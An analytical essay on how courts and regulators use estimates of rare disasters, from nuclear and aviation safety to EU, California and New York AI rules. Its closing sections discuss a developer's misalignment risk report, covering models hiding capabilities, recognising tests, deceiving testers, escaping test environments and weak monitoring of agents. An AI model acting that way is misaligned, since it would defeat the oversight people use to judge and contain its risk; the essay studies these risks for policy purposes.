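Some people have tried to stop AI development themselves, then asked a criminal court to excuse their actions because of a forecast. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front door of an OpenAI office in San Francisco and sat in front of it. One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at a local college for more than 40 years. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told the protesters they could continue if they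 moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused.

Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Stop AI had announced the same defence for two other members, arguing that OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone. According to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, the group often cites a 20% estimate from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and said its trial would be the first to ask a jury about the threat of extinction. A judge cancelled the defence team's subpoena of Altman in December 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

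The jury convicted Kaufmyn of four offences, including trespassing with intent to interfere with a business. She received 14 days in jail and had about a week left to serve, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). It is unclear from published accounts whether the judge let jurors consider a necessity defence. But ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) says the jurors were not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law, which suggests they heard the argument in some form. The prosecutor's statement does not mention the defence. The verdict is therefore poor evidence of what a jury thinks about the risk of extinction.

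Necessity is hard to prove in California. Defendants must prove, on the ordinary civil standard, that they acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger, and genuinely and reasonably believed that the act was necessary. A judge can keep the defence from the jury if the evidence for any of these points is too weak.

A California appeals court did not relax these requirements in *People v. Hsiung*, decided on 30 April 2026. Wayne Hsiung had appealed his convictions over animal rights protests at two poultry farms. According to animallaw.info, he argued that the trial judge was wrong to rule out a necessity defense. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* reports that he lost. The situation had to be "of an emergency nature", and the activists' extensive planning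 suggested that it was not.

A 20% chance of extinction at some unknown date does not meet the requirement of imminent harm, however sincerely a protester believes in it. Raising the estimate to 50% would not help, because the requirement concerns timing. Courts insist on imminence because a distant danger leaves time for lawful action, and because otherwise anyone with an alarming forecast could decide which laws to obey. The requirement works poorly when the decisive step comes long before the harm. If training a certain model made a later disaster unavoidable, the last chance to prevent the disaster would come while it still seemed remote. A defendant who argued this would need evidence that such a step was about to happen at that office, which a general estimate about AI cannot provide.

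The protester would also have to show that blocking the door could reasonably be expected to reduce the danger. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected the necessity defense for people who had disrupted a tax office to protest American policy in El Salvador. It reasoned that such a protest was unlikely to prevent the harm and that citizens could always petition Congress. California courts need not follow that decision, but delaying work at one office for a few hours is also unlikely to prevent the harm the protester fears.

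The November lawsuit makes the defence even harder to establish, because it is a lawful attempt to achieve what the protesters wanted. If the judge dismisses it, a future protester could argue that the courts offer no protection. But American judges have generally said that a legal alternative does not have to succeed to count.

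## How safety regulators have treated estimates of rare disasters

For decades, regulators of nuclear power, aviation and hazardous industry have had to act on estimates of how likely a disaster is when such disasters had happened rarely or never. They have seldom based a decision on such an estimate alone. They trust these estimates more for comparing two designs than for stating a total risk, and they combine them with fixed requirements that a company must meet however small the estimated risk is.

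### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how likely a major reactor accident was. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed using fault trees to calculate the probabilities of many chains of component failures and then combining those probabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor regulation in January 1975 and published the resulting study that October.

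When the NRC published its *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975, American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. That record alone showed only that the yearly chance of a core melt was probably below about 1 in 67 per reactor. Rasmussen's team combined data on failures of pumps, valves and pipes with estimates of human error, and estimated the chance at 1 in 20,000, about 300 times lower. They put the uncertainty in their probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

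The executive summary made the risk sound negligible. The team estimated that a person living near a reactor had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident, and that 100 reactors were no more likely than a meteorite to kill 1,000 people. The meteorite comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. Later in the summary, the team estimated that an accident with a yearly chance of one in a million per reactor would also cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades.

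After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, the NRC asked seven specialists under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that it had understated the uncertainty. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and a weak treatment of common-cause failures. They also said that nobody can prove that an event tree includes every possible accident, and that the calculations were too hard to follow for outsiders to check properly.

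Some of the errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The study did not account for operators improvising in an emergency, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an industry reply, argued that the study was more likely to have overstated the risk than understated it, and that any understatement was by a factor of four at most. That may have been right, but it did not answer the criticism, which concerned how much anyone knew about the risk.

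In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. The statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress said that the NRC no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable, but that it supported wider use of the method. The NRC also gave its staff rules on when they could use the numbers:

- They could compare accident sequences or designs, if these were similar enough for gaps in the data not to spoil the comparison.
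- They could estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a deliberately cautious analysis.
- They could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision.

Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of total risk was unreliable, but it had ranked the dangers usefully, identifying small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect these findings.

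### Safety goals and fixed requirements

Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had never said in numbers how safe a reactor had to be. Investigators of the accident urged it to explain its objectives better, and in 1986 it adopted safety goals. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* gives the figures. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. The NRC also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

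The 0.1% figures are easier to justify to the public than a bare probability because they express the risk as a fraction of risks people already live with. The Reactor Safety Study estimated the yearly risk of death from all accidents at 1 in 1,600, so 0.1% of that is 1 in 1.6 million.

The NRC told its staff to compare the average estimate with the goals and to examine what caused the uncertainty. The goals could not be the sole basis for licensing a plant. A plant also had to comply with the ordinary regulations, including requirements for a containment building and emergency plans. This approach, called defence in depth, means having several layers of protection in case one fails or the analysis behind it is wrong.

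The goals also leave out important harms. An earlier version from 1983 excluded sabotage because the NRC had no basis for measuring the risk, though the NRC promised to do everything necessary to keep that risk very low. Both 0.1% goals concern deaths, so they do not count the loss of homes and farmland. Radiation from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused no prompt deaths, but the accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. A plant could meet the goal for prompt deaths and still have a substantial chance of causing such a disaster.

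Newer rules give risk estimates a larger role but keep fixed requirements. Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules, took effect on 29 April 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that a plant must keep the radiation dose at its boundary below 25 rem over two hours in a standard set of accidents. This limit is about 40 times the dose an average American receives in a year. For other accidents, the applicant must meet risk targets acceptable to the NRC and may not rely on a single piece of equipment, human action or procedure.

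Part 53 drops an older rule that safety systems must still work after any single component fails. The NRC explains that this rule took no account of how much the component mattered to overall risk. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* objects that the remaining limits on relying on one feature reflect outdated assumptions. It also criticises the NRC for leaving applicants to define their own risk measures without a clear baseline. The second objection is stronger, because a company that chooses both the measure and the target can choose ones its design meets. The NRC has since published draft guidance on acceptable measures and targets, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026). The limits on relying on one feature are reasonable as long as the risk estimates could be wrong in ways nobody has noticed.

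### What experience has shown about the estimates

The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the rate estimated in 1975, 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, there should have been about one accident with a melted core. There have been three major ones: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima, where three reactor cores melted. If the 1975 estimate were right, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been about 8%.

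This comparison is rough because the Reactor Safety Study covered only the water-cooled designs then used in the United States, and Chernobyl's reactor was very different. American plants have had one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years. With only one accident, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 200,000 reactor-years to 1 in 900. After half a century, the American record is consistent with the original estimate, but also with a rate 20 times higher or ten times lower.

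Fukushima is more informative about the cause of errors. One tsunami disabled the power supplies that several reactors needed for cooling, so safeguards meant to back each other up failed together. Lewis and colleagues thought the study had handled this kind of failure badly.

Parts of a risk assessment are easier to check than the total. In 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, complained that plant operators' risk assessments assumed workers made far fewer mistakes than experience showed. The NRC's safety advisers replied, in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report*, that ignoring the benefits of risk assessment would be "a disservice to the nation". But they conceded that the group had relied on summaries because the full assessments were not available, and they urged the NRC to make the full versions easier to obtain.

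### One failure in a billion flight hours

Civil aviation has a stricter numerical target than nuclear power. A failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must be so unlikely that no aircraft of that type should ever experience it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that a modern type may make up to a billion flights in total, which implies a rate of about one failure per billion flight hours.

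Regulators originally derived the target from accident records. Serious accidents were happening about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. For new designs to be at least as safe, a plane's systems together should cause no more than one serious accident in ten million hours. Regulators arbitrarily assumed that a plane had about 100 potentially catastrophic types of failure, so they limited each type to one occurrence in a billion flight hours.

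Engineers can often support such a figure for hardware by combining the measured failure rates of separate parts. Software does not wear out, and its faults are design errors that may affect every copy at once. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that testing cannot show a failure rate of one in a billion hours. For software, aviation regulators therefore accept compliance with an industry standard, DO-178C, instead of asking for a failure probability. The standard sets out how a company must write, review and test the software. Software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet 71 objectives, many of which require somebody other than the programmer to check the work.

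Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this process gives engineers a justified prior belief that the software has few or no critical faults. Given that belief, a period without failures supports a prediction covering a period about ten times as long. Regulators also need assurance at first only for the first few aircraft over the first few months, not for the whole life of the fleet. Experience from those flights then supports assurance for a longer period and a larger fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10,000 hours of initial testing might be enough. This reasoning works only if the developers understand almost completely how the system works, what could go wrong and how they have prevented it.

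A good process does not help if engineers specify the wrong behaviour. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing did not classify a malfunction as catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it. The software was therefore exempt from both the one-in-a-billion target and the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Two planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The fleet had made well under a million flights, so its rate of catastrophic failure was roughly a thousand times the target.

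After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, analysts at the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more over its lifetime of about 45 years if nobody fixed the software. That is an average of one crash every three years, which may have made a delay of a few months seem tolerable. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

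### Reasonable practicability in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The phrase goes back to cases such as *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about a miner who died when an unsupported section of tunnel collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In a prosecution under the Act, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

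The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, published numerical guidelines in 2001.

| Yearly risk of death to one person | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between that limit and about 1 in 1,000,000 | Tolerable if the company has done everything reasonably practicable |
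| Below about 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable, though the legal duty still applies |

Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each faces a 1 in 20,000 yearly risk of dying in an accident there. Over 20 years, one death is expected. A safeguard that halves the risk prevents half a death on average, which is worth £1 million if preventing a death is worth £2 million. Under the Hand formula, the company would not have to pay more than £1 million for the safeguard. British nuclear inspectors have suggested multiplying the benefit by up to ten when the risk to the public is high, so this company might have to pay up to £10 million.

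The NRC's advisers had proposed a similar structure in 1980, with an upper limit and a lower goal for each risk. Under this structure, a company's duty does not end when it meets the limit. The decision also depends less on the estimate of total risk, because an adjudicator choosing between safeguards needs to know how much each would reduce the risk, which can be easier to estimate than the risk itself. Feakins and colleagues connect safety cases with this style of regulation, in which the law sets a goal and the company argues that it has met it. However, the Health and Safety Executive first expects a company to follow established good practice, and frontier AI developers have little established practice to follow.

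Under the British guidelines, an industrial site should also have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills at least 50 people. If a regulator kept the expected number of deaths the same, the limit for 1,000 deaths would be 1 in 100,000. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues used one in ten million for the same number of deaths, which is 100 times stricter. A stricter limit may be right for AI, since one company's model can harm people everywhere, but a developer would find it harder to prove that it had met the limit.

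### How American courts review regulators' estimates

A company that dislikes a safety rule, or a campaigner who thinks it is too weak, can ask a court to strike it down. The judges ask whether the regulator stayed within its legal powers and had adequate reasons and evidence, rather than estimating the risk themselves.

In the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the US Supreme Court struck down an Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule that cut workers' permitted exposure to benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency knew benzene caused leukaemia at high doses. It assumed no dose was safe and chose the lowest limit industry could afford, without showing that exposures under the old limit were dangerous. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, said the agency first had to show that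 a significant risk was more likely than not.

Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water could not be a significant risk. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that the agency could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientific opinion supported them.

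The two examples are a million times apart, so they leave most cases undecided. The water example also shows why the unit matters. If 340 million Americans each took five such drinks a day, about 600 a year would die. Both examples concern the risk to one person, so they are a poor guide to a disaster that would kill many people at once. For example, a one in a billion chance of killing everyone on Earth amounts to about eight expected deaths.

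Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the requirement could leave workers unprotected when scientists could not yet measure a risk. The agency issued the same limit again in 1987, this time with an estimate that reducing exposure from the old limit to the new one would cut leukaemia deaths from about 95 to 10 per 1,000 workers over a working lifetime. The requirement led to a better-supported rule but left the higher limit in force for seven more years.

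Three years after the Benzene case, the Supreme Court was much more deferential. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), environmentalists challenged the NRC for telling its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radioactivity. Nobody had yet built a permanent repository. The Court upheld the assumption unanimously. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a reviewing court should generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

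The NRC had acknowledged the uncertainty by discussing how a repository might fail. It had also used the assumption only for a limited purpose and offset it with pessimistic assumptions elsewhere. An AI regulator that relied on a contested forecast could expect more deference if it did the same than if it hid its experts' doubts.

In two later cases, courts stopped the NRC from ignoring a danger. Both arose under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions but does not tell them what to decide. *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006) concerned a storage facility for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The NRC had refused to study the effects of a terrorist attack, partly because it could not quantify the chance of one. The appeals court rejected this reason because the agency could assess the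 risk in words. The court also found it inconsistent for the NRC to call an attack too speculative to study while making great efforts to prevent one.

The NRC then studied the possibility, found no significant effect and won when the opponents sued again. Another appeals court held in 2009 that the Act did not require such a study, because terrorists would cause the harm. The California ruling is still useful if AI developers argue that a regulator should leave out a danger because nobody can quantify it.

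*New York v. NRC* (2012) concerned the storage of used nuclear fuel at plants after their licences expire. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had found that a fire in a storage pool was very unlikely, but had not examined how much damage one would do. The appeals court ruled that an agency must weigh both the probability of a harm and its consequences, and may skip the consequences only if the probability is effectively zero. The court also told the NRC to consider what would happen if the government never built a permanent repository. The NRC issued no final reactor licences for about two years while it completed the analysis.

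The Supreme Court has since weakened this kind of challenge. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, it told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of environmental studies. An agency that briefly examined the consequences of a disaster would now be harder to challenge than one that did not examine them at all.

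For 40 years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. It said courts must still defer to agencies on findings of fact and on policy choices that Congress has left to them.

Suppose a future law let an agency ban AI models that pose an "unreasonable risk", and the agency banned one because it estimated the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. A court would still review the estimate deferentially, as in *Baltimore Gas*. But the judges would decide for themselves whether "unreasonable risk" could include a harm that had never happened, and whether the agency could ignore the model's benefits. They might also decide whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 was unreasonable, depending on how much discretion the law gave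 the agency. Congress could avoid much of this dispute by setting the limit in the law or clearly granting the agency discretion.

### Precaution in the European Union

Under the precautionary principle, European Union regulators may restrict a product while the science is uncertain, before they can show that the risk is significant. *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) shows the limits of this principle. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because resistant bacteria might spread from animals to people and make a related human medicine useless. Nobody had proved that this was happening, and the EU's own scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk.

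The court upheld the ban. It held that authorities need not wait until a risk is fully apparent, but may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk that rests on conjecture. They must first obtain a scientific assessment from independent experts, and the evidence must make the risk plausible. They may reject their experts' conclusion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The EU had done so by citing other parts of the committee's report and research on how resistance spreads.

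Like the German court's decision on the Large Hadron Collider, the *Pfizer* ruling requires evidence of a mechanism and sets no minimum probability. A regulator could use it to restrict AI agents that had already escaped from test environments, even if nobody could estimate how often they would do serious damage. A restriction based only on speculation that a future system might be dangerous would probably fail. Dangers with some experimental support, such as a model that deceives its testers in artificial situations, fall between these two cases. The evidence in *Pfizer* was also indirect, which suggests that a court might accept such laboratory results if experts could explain how they bear on real use.

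### What made these numbers usable

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against the worst events. Probabilities were most useful where regulators had failure data, understood how accidents happen and oversaw designs that changed slowly. AI only partly meets these conditions.

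Rasmussen's team had no data on core meltdowns but did have data on the parts whose failure could lead to one. AI developers can measure some comparable rates, such as how often a filter misses a known type of attack. Recorded break-ins by AI agents are also starting to provide a count of smaller accidents, but not the rate at which such accidents would grow into catastrophes.

The mechanisms of an AI catastrophe are also less clear than those of a reactor accident. A reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts, so analysts could work backwards from that one event. An AI catastrophe has no such single necessary step. For some kinds of misuse, such as ransomware, the steps that follow the model's help are familiar, but the processes inside the model are not. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic,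 because training produces that logic and no engineer designs it part by part. The lack of a blueprint also makes fixed guarantees hard to give. A regulator can require two separate safeguards, but it cannot yet verify that a model will never act to bypass them.

A failure record is useful only for systems similar in design to those that produced it. The Reactor Safety Study did not estimate the risk from the 1,000 reactors that might be running in 2000, because they would differ from the ones it had analysed. An airliner type may fly for decades, but developers replace their leading AI models within months and change the tools and instructions around them even more often.

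Estimates of rare failures are also more reliable when nobody is trying to cause those failures, as was mostly true for reactors and aircraft. But people who attack an AI model adapt to its safeguards, so a failure rate measured last month may not hold today.

The NRC's 1979 rules for its staff therefore suit AI well. A regulator can use probabilities to decide which of two safeguards prevents more attacks, and can rely on a measured rate where the data are good and conditions are stable. It should not approve a model mainly on the basis of an estimate of the total risk of catastrophe. It could also follow aviation's practice of first approving a few units for a short time, then extending approval as experience accumulates. That works only if the first failures are likely to be small and the developer can withdraw the model.

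## What AI rules now ask of a risk estimate

None of the main AI safety rules in Europe or the United States sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, whereas the nuclear safety goals set one for deaths near a reactor. The European Union expects developers to estimate the risk and choose their own limit. California makes large developers publish how they assess the risk, and New York will soon do the same.

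### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as those to public health and safety. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary and does not prove compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the chapter on safety and security, while Meta refused and must show its compliance another way.

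A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will judge risks and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each model, it must then consider at least four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It writes scenarios for each danger and models them with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" (Measure 3.3).

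Under Measure 3.4, the developer must "estimate the probability and severity of harm". It can do this entirely in words, for example by calling a risk "moderate", or by combining a probability of "unlikely" with an impact of "high". It can also use scores, such as a probability of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, or give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros.

The developer next compares the model with the risk tiers in its framework (Measure 4.1). These tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must define them by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. The probability it has just estimated may therefore play no direct part in the decision. It matters mainly as support for the tiers, because the developer must justify its claim that they keep the risk acceptable.

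The comparison must include a safety margin. Suppose a developer's tier begins where a model can break into a well-defended company network in half of its attempts, and a new model succeeds in 40%. The developer's earlier tests underestimated its models by about 10 percentage points, and it expects better tools to add another 5 within months. With that margin, the developer should treat the model's success rate as 55%, which puts the model in the tier. Samwald and colleagues list both later improvements and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the things a margin should reflect. The second is valuable because a developer that has often been too optimistic should need a larger margin.

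Under Measure 4.2, the developer may "only proceed" if it determines the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then repeat the assessment. Measure 7.2 requires a report to the AI Office that justifies the decision, details the margin, and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification "would no longer hold".

### What the Code leaves undecided

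A rule about risk needs an acceptable level of risk and a required level of confidence in the assessment. The Code sets neither, and the developer proposes both. One developer could accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe and another could reject it, and both could follow the procedure correctly. The margin has to be "appropriate", which a developer that is 70% sure of its assessment might claim as readily as one that is 99% sure.

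The developer also decides what to do when others disagree. It must send the AI Office any available reports from its outside evaluators and say whether their views influenced its decision, but it does not have to follow their advice. Unlike a nuclear operator, it does not need a licence before it starts. An official who thinks the risk is too high has to use the AI Act's powers, and the developer can challenge the result in the EU's courts.

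Some of this vagueness is justified, because a numerical limit written in 2025 would have had little evidence behind it and methods are changing quickly. Because the Code requires state-of-the-art estimation, the duty can also become stricter without an amendment. If several developers learned to produce well-supported percentages, the AI Office could argue that a competitor's "unlikely" was no longer good enough.

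Until then, the Code gives a developer little reason to choose a number. "Unlikely" meets the requirement and is hard to prove wrong. If the developer writes "between 0.1% and 1%", people are more likely to ask about the method and compare the answer with other companies' figures. The AI Office could change this by publishing the probability range it will assume for each word, so that a developer that disliked the range would have to supply its own.

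### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts, and it can request access to the source code for those tests. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

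The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". This standard is closer to the *Pfizer* ruling on antibiotics than to the American Benzene case. Officials need evidence that the danger is real, but they do not have to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not, or even estimate its probability.

A developer can also be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, which may make developers cautious about giving precise figures. But the AI Office can ask for the calculations behind a figure, and for any internal estimates behind a term such as "low risk", so a developer gains less from being vague than it would if only the public were reading.

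The Commission appears to have announced no fines or recalls under these powers in their first four months, so nobody knows yet how much risk it will tolerate or what it will do when a developer and an outside evaluator disagree.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

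California's legal definition of "catastrophic risk" includes events far smaller than extinction. Experts in the LEAP survey considered an event of roughly this size far more likely than one that killed a tenth of humanity. A developer's estimate under this definition is therefore not comparable with most estimates of existential risk. The word "material" in the definition does not set a minimum probability.

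The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models take extremely large amounts of computing power to train. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risk from models they use internally. They may remove trade secrets from published documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

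California law forbids a developer from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its frontier models, unless the statement is reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Suppose a company tells the public that the yearly risk is "low" while its own staff estimate it at 1 in 50. To win a case, the attorney general would have to show that 1 in 50 is not low. If the company had published a figure of 1 in 10,000, the contradiction would be obvious. The ban therefore gives a dishonest developer a reason to describe the risk in words instead of numbers. An honest developer has less reason to avoid numbers, because the exception should protect an estimate that later turns out to be wrong, especially if the developer recorded how it reached the figure.

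A duty to follow one's own framework can also encourage developers to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a complaint by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that Anthropic supplemented its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which had no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed out that Anthropic had played a key role in passing SB 53, at some political risk, and had argued for a stronger version of the law.

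New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. The amendments removed this ban, which was the only provision in either state's law that would have forced a court to decide how large a risk was too large. The ban would also have given developers a strong reason to produce estimates in their defence.

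| | EU Code and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must provide | An estimate of probability and severity, in numbers or words | A framework and summaries of its risk assessments | Much the same as California |
| Highest acceptable probability | The developer proposes it | None | None |
| Power to stop a release | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

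Federal law could replace both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which leaked in 2026, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger in some ways than the Frontier Act, a rival bill in Congress, but it would have displaced so much state law that he did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. In late October a federal replacement was still a proposal.

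### Anthropic's claim that the risk was low

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a developer reasons under rules like these. Its misalignment section focuses on two models that existed by 15 July, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was "low". It based this conclusion on eight claims and graded the most important ones in words.

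| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| The models have strong capabilities that they hide | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from misalignment the company knows about | Low |
| Severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some situations | Low |
| Something would mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from the kind that appears only in some situations | Likely |
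| Something would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment throughout a model | Somewhat likely |

The other two claims are that the company has considered enough routes to harm and that the risk from someone deliberately misaligning a model is low.

Four lines of evidence support the "very unlikely" in the third row: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how the company trained the current models, and tests for misalignment. Each alone showed only that such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic can legitimately draw a stronger conclusion from all four. Suppose a reader starts at 50%, and the four lines would separately lower this to 20%, 35%, 35% and 20%. If they are independent, together they lower it to about 2%. But if they would all fail for the same reason, perhaps because a misaligned model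 could recognise when people were checking it, the reader should go no lower than about 20%.

Anthropic acknowledged this weakness. It listed as limitations that models might recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. It also thought the evidence could plausibly still support its previous rating of "very low", but chose the worse rating. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with voluntarily disclosing alarming facts, including that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without restrictions or monitoring. If a regulator punished every such admission, companies would soon make fewer of them.

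### Why METR agreed with the conclusion but not the argument

In their October 2026 review for METR, which they described as relatively lightweight, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk had been low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less trust in the safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

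Anthropic's internal version of the report contained examples omitted from the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have had too much confidence in one of the main safeguards, even if every sentence in that report was true.

The reason for agreeing that a risk is low affects how long the conclusion will last. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 40% chance that the safeguards would then fail, and a 1% chance that the model would be able to cause a catastrophe and would try. The risk is

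0.05 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0002,

or 1 in 5,000. If the last figure rose to 50% for a more capable successor, the risk would be 1 in 100, although nothing about the company's training or safeguards had become worse. A safety case that depends on limited capabilities can be sound for one model and useless for the next.

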